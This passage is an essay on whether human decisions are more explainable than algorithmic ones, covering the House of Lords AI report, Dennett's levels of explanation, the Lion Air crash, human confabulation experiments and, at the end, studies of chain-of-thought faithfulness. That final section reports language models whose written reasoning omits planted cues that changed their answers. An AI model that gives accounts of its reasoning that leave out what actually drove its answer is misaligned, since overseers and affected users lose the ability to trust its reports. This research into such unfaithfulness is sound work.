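### What the House of Lords asked for

One of their main targets is *AI in the UK*, which the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published in April 2018. The committee accepted that full technical transparency, which lets experts see how a system has been put together, was difficult or even impossible for some systems and unhelpful in many cases. But it called such transparency "imperative" in certain safety-critical situations, and said regulators should be able to insist on more transparent kinds of AI in those situations even if these were less accurate.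 It also said no system should have a substantial impact on anyone's life without a "full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". It said this might mean delaying the use of deep neural networks.

Zerilli and colleagues object that human decision-makers could not meet such a standard either. They fear that it would keep accurate models out of the fields that stand to gain most from them. Some witnesses had already told the committee that it was unrealistic to expect more of AI than of people, whose decisions can also seem illogical or impenetrable. The UK Government also warned, in its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the development of AI.

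The committee's position was more moderate than Zerilli and colleagues suggest. It distinguished technical transparency from explainability, which means giving people the information and logic behind a decision. It thought explainability would usually be more useful to citizens, but said the choice between the two should depend on the context and the stakes, which is close to the fourth premise. Zerilli and colleagues say the committee considered technical transparency imperative in law, medicine and finance, but those fields come from a list of areas where witnesses wanted systems to be highly intelligible, whether through technical transparency or explainability.

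Their complaint about the word "full" is fairer. The committee did not say how full an explanation had to be, and no country requires judges to explain fully, before they are appointed, how they will reach their sentences.

### Three levels of explanation

To work out how much an explanation should contain, Zerilli and colleagues turn to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain what something does:

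- A physical-level explanation describes what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics and chemistry.
- A design-level explanation describes how the parts work together. Dennett's example is a child who can operate a video recorder because they know what each button is designed to do, without knowing any of the physics.
- An intentional-level explanation treats the thing as a rational agent and describes its behaviour in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons.

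Suppose Mary stays in on Saturday night. The explanation at the intentional level is that she spent a lot last week and wants to save money to buy a home. An explanation at the physical or design level would require cataloguing the states of billions of neurons as she made up her mind. Even if neuroscientists could do this, Mary's friends would not understand her decision any better.

On Dennett's approach, it is legitimate to explain a system's behaviour at the intentional level, in terms of beliefs and desires, if doing so reliably predicts what the system will do. No one has to find those beliefs and desires in the brain. Zerilli and colleagues likewise take no position on whether beliefs are real. They regard talk of beliefs and reasons as a useful simplification of whatever happens in the brain.

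Zerilli and colleagues think that practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do, calls for intentional-level explanations because it starts from beliefs and desires. In their view, official decisions have the same form as Mary's. A judge sentencing an offender has to consider many more beliefs than Mary did, such as those about the law and the offender's past, but still has to justify an action by giving reasons for it. Since models now do some of this work, Zerilli and colleagues want the models' decisions explained at the same level. They add that, as far as they know, human decision-makers have never had to provide anything like a design-level explanation.

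They also draw on research into how people explain things to one another. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed this research after surveying more than 250 publications from the social sciences. Zerilli and colleagues take three features of everyday explanation from this review:

- Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, so a refused applicant wants to know why the bank did not approve the loan.
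- They are selective. People expect to hear one or two important causes, and a loan officer who mentions a low income and a missed payment does not need to go through the rest of the file.
- They are social. An explanation is part of a conversation, in which the person explaining takes account of what the other person already believes.

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed rules for cooperative conversation, which include saying only what is necessary and relevant. A bank that answered an applicant's question with millions of fitted numbers would break both rules.

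This supports the second premise as a claim about what people usually want to hear, but it does not show that the usual kind of explanation is enough for every purpose. Miller reports that cognitive biases influence which causes people select, so a loan officer may leave out the cause that an applicant most needs to know. Zerilli and colleagues themselves accept that an explanation can be adequate for its intended audience and "totally inadequate" for others. The second premise therefore needs to specify whom the reasons are good enough for.

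### Explaining a plane crash

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some failures can be explained only at the design level. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 that crashed into the Java Sea. They date the crash to 2017, but it happened on 29 October 2018. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reports that all 189 people on board died, and that an automated flight-control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from the single sensor it used to measure the plane's angle.

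At the intentional level, MCAS "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This describes what happened but would not help anyone prevent another crash. Many different designs could have produced the same false belief, and an engineer needs to know that this design depended on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh call this the argument from determination, because the design of an algorithm determines what it will "believe" and "decide".

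Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they think decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. Engineers can often inspect the design of an algorithm, whereas neuroscientists cannot yet trace how a brain produces a particular belief or intention. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that more transparency is feasible for algorithms and that people should demand it by default. They also argue that people are more responsible for what algorithms do because engineers can change an algorithm much more easily than anyone can change a brain.

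Zerilli and colleagues could reply that the crash investigation did not hold the machine to a higher standard than the people. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the single sensor and gaps in the maintenance log. The investigators also examined how the pilots reacted. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Explaining the crash by the pilots' beliefs and aims would not have uncovered that mistaken assumption. The investigators looked below the level of reasons for both the pilots and the software because they needed to prevent another crash.

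To keep the idea of a consistent standard, this reply has to give up the claim that intentional-level explanations are always enough. The Lords committee had made a similar point about self-driving cars. A car's owner may want to know why it chose a particular route, while an accident investigator will probably need much more detail to find out why it crashed.

The same distinction applies to the loan applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment. "We refused the loan because you missed a payment in March" is enough for the applicant to notice the mistake and complain. The bank's engineers need to know that the software matches payment records to customers by name alone, or the software will keep making the same mistake. So the second premise is plausible about what the bank should tell the applicant, but false about what it should be able to tell its engineers or a regulator.

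The crash is weaker evidence about opaque models, because MCAS was conventional software written by engineers who could say what each part was for. Even the developers of a deep neural network may be unable to follow its fitted numbers, so a design-level explanation may be no more feasible for the network than for a brain. In that case, Günther and Kasirzadeh's default would not require one.

### Four explanations of an insurance premium

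For the third premise, Zerilli and colleagues have to show that a model can provide something like a person's reasons. They rely on *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), which reviewed technical and legal writing on explanation and identified four styles that could be used with any kind of model. In one of its examples, an insurer's model classes an imaginary driver called Sarah as ineligible for the cheapest premium. Sarah is 35, has been driving for 17 years, and has had one accident, which was not her fault. She drives 800 miles a month, does 20% of her driving at night, and breaks the speed limit about once every two months.

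| Style | What the insurer might tell Sarah |
|---|---|
| Input influence | Your age (−−−) and driving experience (−−−) greatly reduced your predicted chance of an accident. Your night trips (++) and monthly mileage (+) increased it. |
| Sensitivity | You would have qualified if 10% or less of your driving took place at night, or if you drove 700 miles a month or less. |
| Case-based | A previous customer, Claire, was 38 and had 18 years' experience. She drove 850 miles a month, 25% of her trips were at night, and she had one accident in the following year. |
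| Demographic | 29% of female drivers and 26% of drivers who regularly travel at night qualified for the cheapest premium. |

An input influence explanation is a feature attribution, and a sensitivity explanation is a counterfactual. Zerilli and colleagues think all four styles of explanation are at the intentional level, and these two especially. They compare the input influence style to a judge's remarks on sentencing.

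Some styles resemble everyday explanations more than others do. The sensitivity explanation is contrastive because it shows Sarah what would have got her the cheapest premium instead of the one she was offered. The demographic explanation doesn't even show which facts about her made a difference. None of the four styles is social in Miller's sense unless Sarah can ask a follow-up question and get an answer suited to what she already knows.

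Binns and colleagues made up cases about loans, insurance and other matters, wrote explanations for them in several styles, and asked people how fair the decisions seemed. They did not test whether any style matched a model's workings. They interviewed 19 people in a laboratory and ran two online experiments with 325 and 65 people. The style of explanation mattered mainly when people could compare several styles, and they concluded that there may be no best one.

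The interviews provide some support for Zerilli and colleagues. One participant read that existing debts had counted −7 against a loan applicant, and replied that debts were relevant but the number seemed out of proportion. Someone might dispute a loan officer's reasons in the same way. But another participant objected to judging a person by comparison with others, and said the statistics were "not reasons for why you'd make a decision".

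### Whether a list of factors gives reasons

Zerilli and colleagues consider weights "classic exemplars of intentional stance logic". They use "weights" to mean how much each factor counted in a decision, as when a judge says that an early guilty plea mattered a great deal and the offender's youth only a little. Sarah's list of pluses and minuses looks similar.

But a list of this form does not have to contain any reasons. A baker could list warmth (+++) and salt (−) as influences on how far dough rose, but dough does not have reasons for rising. The judge's weights are reasons because of the beliefs and aims behind them. For example, the judge may believe that a guilty plea spares witnesses a trial and want to encourage such pleas. Sarah's list shows only that night driving increased her predicted risk.

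The list reads more naturally as a causal explanation. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, uses a common philosophical account on which one thing causally explains another if the second changes along with the first when other causes are held fixed. Weak references explain why a job applicant was rejected if better ones would have improved the applicant's chances. This can be true whether or not the system that rejected the applicant has beliefs, and Vaassen notes that many authors deny that current algorithms have an intentional level. A list of influences summarises how some inputs affected an output without describing the system's parts, so it is not a design-level explanation either.

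Zerilli and colleagues might answer that Dennett's test is whether an explanation predicts behaviour. Sarah's list would pass if someone could reliably predict the model's decisions by treating the model as though it believed night driving was dangerous and wanted to charge dangerous drivers more. This would work for a model that adds a fixed number of points for each factor. But it fails for the two lending models with identical Shapley values, since nobody could tell from the list whether clearing one flag would win the applicant the loan. Naming familiar factors therefore doesn't by itself make a list of weights an intentional-level explanation. A counterfactual does better because it predicts the effect of one particular change, though it may not predict the effect of any other.

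The label matters less than whether the list can serve as reasons, and Zerilli and colleagues ask only for explanations "analogous" to intentional ones. They do not mention Miller's finding that people are unsatisfied with a statistical pattern as an explanation unless they also learn what causes it. Most drivers can work out why driving at night might lead to accidents, but not why their choice of web browser would.

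The insurer could add the missing part by saying, "We charge more to drivers who are likely to have accidents, and driving in the dark is more dangerous." That explanation refers to beliefs and aims, but they are the insurer's. The model's part of the explanation is a causal claim about which factors changed its output, and its users must explain why those factors justify a higher price. If they cannot, as with the browser, the third premise fails because nobody can offer reasons like the recruiter's or judge's.

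Another difference, according to Peters, is that people who give reasons often commit themselves to acting in line with them. A loan officer who says that a missed payment was decisive will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant with a missed payment the same way, so the stated reason can become a better guide to the officer's later decisions even if it did not cause the first one. A program that explains a model's output has no such effect on the model, so an inaccurate explanation stays inaccurate. Such commitments do not make people more consistent than models overall, since a fixed model can give identical files identical scores without them.

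### Models with no reasons to report

Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument, the argument from proper black boxes, is that some models have no reasons that anyone could report. They imagine a neural network that takes in 1,200 numbers describing the colours of pixels and decides whether there is a dog in the picture. Inside the network, these numbers combine into higher-level features. People may recognise some of these as edges or patterns of colour, but another might be

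x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the value of one pixel. If this feature was decisive, an accurate list of influences would have to include it, and no ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to it. Günther and Kasirzadeh call a model a proper black box if people have no access to its "reasons" in this sense.

A counterfactual does not solve the problem. Perhaps the network would have found a dog if the second pixel had been blue. To treat this as a reason, we would have to say the network believes that the pixel's colour matters to whether there is a dog. But changing the same pixel in the next picture might make no difference, so this supposed belief would not reliably predict the network's output. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that the intentional level therefore does not apply by Dennett's own test.

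Günther and Kasirzadeh also consider an approximation, such as a saliency map that highlights the dog's ears. People could understand it, but it would not be what the network computed. They add that nobody could verify whether it was faithful, because nobody knows what the original feature means. They conclude that people have to rely on design-level explanations for such models, and so accept a double standard until better methods exist.

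They are too pessimistic about checking explanations. Researchers can cover the dog's ears and run the network again without being able to interpret any of its internal features. Adebayo and colleagues did not need to interpret those features either when they used a randomisation test to expose unfaithful saliency maps.

A more basic problem is that the argument depends on finding beliefs in a network's individual features, when beliefs should be attributed to the network as a whole. Nobody expects a single neuron in Mary's brain to correspond to the belief that she spent too much last week. People attribute that belief to Mary as a whole because it helps them predict what she will do. Similarly, one strange feature inside a network does not show that the whole network is unpredictable at the intentional level. The description "It takes anything with fur and four legs for a dog" might predict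 the network's answers well, including its mistakes about cats. Researchers would have to test this for each network. Günther and Kasirzadeh say only that there might be no such description. That is true, but it does not establish how many models are proper black boxes.

The argument also has less force for loans and insurance, where the inputs have meanings. The insurer's model might combine Sarah's age, mileage and night driving into something as strange as the formula above. It could still be true that driving less at night would have lowered her premium, and she would understand that. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that people can understand the factors in the insurance example. They also agree with Zerilli and colleagues about some transparent models and chess computers, whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs and intentions to them.

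The third premise is much less secure for scans and photographs, since a single pixel means nothing to a patient. But Günther and Kasirzadeh's remedy would not help the patient either. A hospital could disclose the network's architecture, its training data and even the formula for the decisive feature, and the patient would still not know why the network had flagged the scan. Specialists might use this information to look for faults in the network, which is a good reason to disclose it to them. If the patient is entitled to reasons, the hospital has to get them from somewhere else, such as a doctor's own diagnosis, or stop using the network for that decision.

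Human experts sometimes cannot explain their judgments either. A radiologist may recall a patient because a scan looks wrong, without being able to name the feature that caused the suspicion. If the hospital accepts this because the radiologist is usually right, it needs another reason to reject an equally accurate network because its output doesn't identify the feature. One possible reason is that the radiologist could explain more if asked, but this reason holds only if the answer would describe what actually prompted the recall.

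## How well people can explain their own decisions

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that a radiologist's answer would reliably do that. Their first premise is that people cannot report the mental processes that produce their decisions. They add that people often invent sensible-sounding reasons afterwards without realising it, which psychologists call confabulation. The evidence for it comes mainly from experiments in which researchers control something that might affect a choice and then ask people to explain their choice.

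### Reasons for preferring identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), describes the most famous of these experiments. Under the pretext of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

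In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to make them think of Tide. Across eight such word pairs, memorising the words raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the words when they explained their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

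People also blamed things that had made no difference. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a decision by working out what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would, rather than by looking inward. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because of the people there may only have considered why people generally enjoy parties. On this account, people's explanations are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

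Nisbett and Bellows tested this account in an experiment that resembled hiring. Participants read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had excellent academic results, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and estimated how each fact had affected their ratings. The researchers worked out the true effects by comparing the ratings of participants given different versions. A separate group guessed the effects without reading any application.

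The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

| Judgment | Participants' reports and true effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants correctly reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows that academic results ought to count. Their reports on the other three judgments were almost useless and closely resembled the guesses of people who had never seen the file. If recruiters are like these participants, their stated reasons may reveal little beyond common beliefs about what makes a good employee.

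### What the critics dispute

These results are contested. Each correlation in the table compares averages for only five facts, so it cannot show whether a participant knew what had influenced her. Other psychologists reanalysed the data with different statistical tests and found clear evidence that participants had access to their own reasoning.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that their own data may reflect demand characteristics, cues about the answer an experimenter expects. In the film experiment, for example, the experimenter apologised for the noise before asking whether it had affected the ratings, which may have encouraged people to say yes. Nisbett and Wilson accept that such cues could have contributed to some results, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of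 position to avoid looking foolish. They had also deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they report that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

The word-pair experiment also provides only limited evidence that any particular student's explanation was wrong. If memorising the words raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, and their stated reasons could have been correct.

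The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment does not test introspection into decision-making. It claims that researchers have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and that people might observe the process without knowing its causes. This may defend introspection, but it is little help to someone who wants an explanation, such as a rejected job applicant who wants to know what caused the rejection. A recruiter who describes their own deliberation accurately may still leave out that cause.

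### Defending a choice one did not make

A difference between groups shows that some people's explanations are wrong, but not whose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals whose explanations were wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

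Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Including swaps they said afterwards they had noticed brought the total to no more than 26%. The similarity of the faces made no difference to how often they noticed. Participants with unlimited time to choose noticed more often, but even they caught no more than 27% of swaps at the time when the faces looked quite different. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

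People who missed the swap explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as the woman's smile, even though the face in front of them was solemn. Independent raters found that explanations of swapped choices were as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones.

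So a confident, detailed explanation is poor evidence that someone knows why they made a decision. Johansson and colleagues go further and suggest that people may also confabulate about their ordinary choices, since the two sets of explanations were so alike. The experiment does not establish this, because a true explanation and a false one can sound alike. Peters points out that participants who received the wrong photograph never gave reasons for their original choice, so nobody knows whether those reasons would have been accurate. Choosing a face also had no consequences, whereas a loan officer would probably notice if a refusal had turned into an approval.

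### When people do know what moved them

More recent research suggests that people understand their own decisions better than earlier work implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described nine features of each home, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each feature. To estimate the true weights, the researchers fitted simple models to each person's choices, much as LIME fits a simple model to the outputs of an opaque one.

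The average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 in one experiment and 0.86 in a repeat with different choices. When people chose between films instead of homes, it was 0.57. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

Other participants then saw someone else's choices and tried to work out that person's weights, with a cash bonus for accuracy. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. So the people who made the choices seemed to know something about those choices that outsiders could not work out. The experiment with the job application had shown no such advantage.

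The researchers made accurate reports easier by telling participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The task was also easier because about half of those who chose between homes relied on a single feature, which is simple to report. Without the people who relied on a single feature, the average correlation was still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with 17% by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted it.

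These findings fit Nisbett and Wilson's account of when reports are accurate better than they first seem to. The size of a home is listed in the table and is an obvious reason to rent it, whereas the position of a pair of stockings is not listed anywhere and is not a reason to buy them. But Morris and colleagues provide evidence against the further claim that even people who explain their decisions correctly are only guessing as an outsider would.

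Shoppers, students and online volunteers took part in these experiments, so the results apply to professionals only by analogy. A loan file resembles the table of homes because it lists facts that an officer is supposed to weigh. On this evidence, an officer may well know how much income and missed payments usually count in their decisions, but is less likely to know whether an applicant's accent or appearance also counted. Morris and colleagues add that people may be motivated to remain ignorant of their social biases, or may not want to admit them.

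A bank could test this by fitting a simple model to several hundred of a loan officer's decisions and comparing the model with the reasons in the officer's letters. This would be more demanding than the test with homes, where participants described their general habits after 100 choices, because a loan applicant needs the reasons for one decision.

### Why people seem easier to understand than algorithms

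Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people ask more of machines because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) tested whether people do overestimate this, using three experiments with about 400 people each, recruited online. Half of the participants read about a judge assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist diagnosing a disease from MRI scans. The other half read about an algorithm doing the same job.

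Some participants rated their understanding of how the decision-maker worked on a scale from 1 to 7. Others first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know something. People tend to realize how little they know about something when they have to explain how it works, so a large difference between the two groups' ratings suggests that people begin with an illusion of understanding.

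| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing job applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain lowered the ratings by about two points for people and by about one point or less for algorithms. The gap between the judge and the algorithm fell from 1.39 points to 0.19, but a gap of 0.80 remained for recruiters.

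Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises partly because people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that an expert decides in much the same way. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are bad at it. In the first group, trying to explain lowered the ratings by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. In the second group, it lowered them by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that was no longer significant. In another experiment, asking people to write about how they differed from a radiologist reduced the drop for the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36, but had no significant effect on the drop for the algorithm.

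This is good evidence that people are overconfident about how well they understand human experts, but it supports only part of Zerilli and colleagues' suspicion. Bonezzi and colleagues report separate experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, but the ratings in the table do not show that the illusion causes this difference. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, suggests another reason for trusting experts. Becoming a judge takes many years of competition, so people may see a judge's career as a sign of sound judgment. Young adds that a good track record could reassure people about an algorithm in the same way.

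The ratings also measure how well people think they understand, so they cannot show that people understand judges as badly as algorithms. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that knowledge of social norms makes human decisions easier to understand. Most people know, for instance, that judges are supposed to consider a defendant's criminal record, so even someone who cannot describe a judge's reasoning in detail may understand it better than what happens inside a neural network. That knowledge would mislead them if the judge had departed from the norm.

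### Reasons as commitments

Peters accepts that people confabulate but denies that this makes them as opaque as models. One of Peters's objections is that Zerilli and colleagues' conclusion doesn't follow from their premise. They argue that because people are "frequently mistaken" about their motives, human decisions are not more transparent than those of algorithms. But people who are frequently mistaken are also sometimes right, and in those cases a human explanation could be more transparent than a model's. Zerilli and colleagues may have meant only that human decisions are not more transparent in general. Peters's objection would then not apply to their claim, but their premise would no longer justify treating every human explanation as equally doubtful as a model's.

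The other objection is that giving a reason commits people to acting on it later, whereas explaining a model's output does not change the model. Peters cites follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments as evidence that such commitments affect behaviour. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they tended to choose the face they had defended, even though they had originally rejected it. In a political version, researchers misled people about their own ratings of a policy statement. Many did not notice and defended the opposite view. Their attitudes were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

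In Peters's example, a model that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, but a post hoc explanation attributes a high score to age because the two are correlated in the records. A judge who relied on ethnicity but cited age would be inclined to use age in later cases, whereas the model would continue to rely on ethnicity.

This difference is real, but it makes people transparent only in a limited way. The explanation comes too late for the first defendant, whose sentence may have depended on something other than the stated reason. Even after committing to consider age, the judge might still be influenced by ethnicity as well and mention only age. The follow-up experiments are also a poor example of self-knowledge, because people became consistent with a choice they had never made and did not know that their preference had changed.

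Peters also argues that people would constantly accuse one another of inconsistency if their stated reasons were generally unreliable, and that they rarely do. This may hold among colleagues who see each other's decisions every day, but a loan applicant usually sees only one decision, so cannot tell whether the officer approved someone else with the same missed payment. Peters acknowledges that he knows of no study comparing how well people's explanations and explanations of models predict later decisions.

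Peters also defends experts who cannot give a reason for their judgments. A doctor may have learned explicit rules in training, applied them until they became automatic, and then forgotten them. The doctor's intuition is now opaque but began as sound reasoning, whereas a network finds patterns in data without ever having reasons for them. That could justify some trust in a radiologist who cannot say why a scan looks wrong. But as Peters concedes, people also absorb stereotypes until they become automatic, and a doctor may be unable to tell whether an intuition comes from forgotten rules or from a stereotype.

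### Courts, records and appeals

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure objects to comparing a single human mind with a single model. In Peters's summary, Maclure argues that institutions govern human decisions through judicial norms and social checks, which may make up for the limits of individual minds. A judge, for example, hears arguments from both sides and gives reasons in public, and another court can review the result. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* similarly argues that clients often follow a solicitor's advice without a full explanation, but the solicitor works under professional rules and is prepared to justify the advice if necessary. Financial regulators and other public decision-makers are also subject to appeal and scrutiny.

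Appeals offer limited protection. An appeal court usually looks for legal errors or a clearly unreasonable result. If the law gives a judge discretion, for example over the length of a sentence within a permitted range, the court seldom replaces the judge's view with its own. Many decisions are never reviewed, and a rejected job applicant may have nobody to appeal to. The law also varies in how far it requires decision-makers to give reasons.

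More importantly, a reviewer normally judges whether the stated reasons are good enough and has little way to tell whether they were the real ones. If a judge gave a long sentence out of dislike for a defendant's manner but sincerely attributed it to the defendant's record, the written reasons would pass review as long as the record supported them. Review ensures that an acceptable reason exists and lets the defendant correct factual errors in the record, but it does much less to reveal why the judge chose that sentence over a shorter one that the record would also have supported.

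Institutions can also check models. A bank could keep a record of every score, have employees hear appeals and bring in outside auditors. Maclure's argument therefore does not show that a court is more transparent than a model with equally good checks, though it is a strong reply to anyone who thinks experiments on individuals settle how transparent a court is.

### How much of the premise survives

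People cannot give a complete account of what caused their decisions, so Zerilli and colleagues are right that nobody could meet a literal demand for a full explanation. They go too far if they mean that people have no special knowledge of their own reasons. When people deliberately weigh a list of explicit facts, they can often report accurately how much weight they gave each one, and do so better than someone who watches them choose.

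The evidence is most troubling for influences that people would not regard as good reasons, such as an applicant's looks, which are also the influences that someone who suspects discrimination most needs to know about. A model may be less opaque than a person here. If a bank suspects that applicants' names affect its model's scores, it can rerun the model on the same file with a different name. It could also send its loan officers matched files that differ only in the name, but that would show a tendency across many decisions, not why one officer refused one applicant.

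## Whether the reasons given by language models can be believed

A bank could also send matched files to a language model, which is trained to continue text and is the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A credit-scoring model returns only a number, but a language model can produce a refusal with a reason, such as that the applicant's debts are high for the income. It can then answer questions about the missed payment, without a separate explanation method such as LIME. The result looks much like a loan officer's account of a refusal, and it may likewise leave out the factor that made the difference.

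### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model writes its reply about a word at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought, the answer can depend on that reasoning. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length.

An explanation that the user asks for afterwards cannot have influenced the answer. The model writes it by continuing a conversation that already contains the file and the refusal. A plausible reason for refusing such a file is a natural continuation, whether or not that reason affected the decision.

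Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more likely to be the real basis for that answer than an explanation written afterwards, but it can still be misleading. The calculations that produce each word do not appear in the text. An applicant's religion could therefore affect the decision directly, or lead the model to describe the same debt as more worrying, without being mentioned in the reasoning.

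### Planting a cue and looking for it

Researchers usually test stated reasons by planting an influence themselves. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. As Richard Young (2026) explains in *Lie to Me*, they added features to prompts that favoured a particular answer, such as an opinion attributed to an authority. The features shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. Later studies, including Young's, follow four steps:

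1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

According to Young, Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that when a cue changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the cue 25% of the time. The figure for DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue was longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so greater length was not a sign of candour. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledged cues more often than earlier models did, but warned that this did not make them highly faithful.

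Young repeated the test on 12 models from 2025 and early 2026 whose weights are public. The models answered 498 questions on academic subjects, with and without a cue pointing to a wrong answer. Another language model then judged whether their reasoning acknowledged the cue.

| What the cue told the model | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
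| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag listed this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. This doesn't necessarily mean the model had become more honest, because Young's cues were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed.

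The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. A second procedure, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three language models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68.3% and 98.9%. The percentages are therefore too uncertain to rank models precisely, but both procedures found many cases where the reasoning omitted a cue that had changed the answer.

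Young also searched for keywords in the models' reasoning and in the final answers meant for the user. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, but they were instructed only to select one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons. The gap still matters when a bank keeps the reasoning to itself and sends applicants only the final answer.

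### Asking the model afterwards

In December 2025, Mehta gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions with a misleading cue and told them to think step by step (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026). Their replies mentioned the cue in 20.7% of cases. When he then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes in 99.4% of cases.

Mehta's experiment does not establish his conclusion that the models saw the cues and chose not to report them. Unlike Young, he counted every case, even when the cue had not changed the answer and the model had no influence to report. The cue was still in the conversation when he asked about it, so a model could find it by rereading the question. Asking directly about hints may also have prompted the models to say yes, much as the experimenter's apology for the noise may have prompted participants in Nisbett and Wilson's film experiment.

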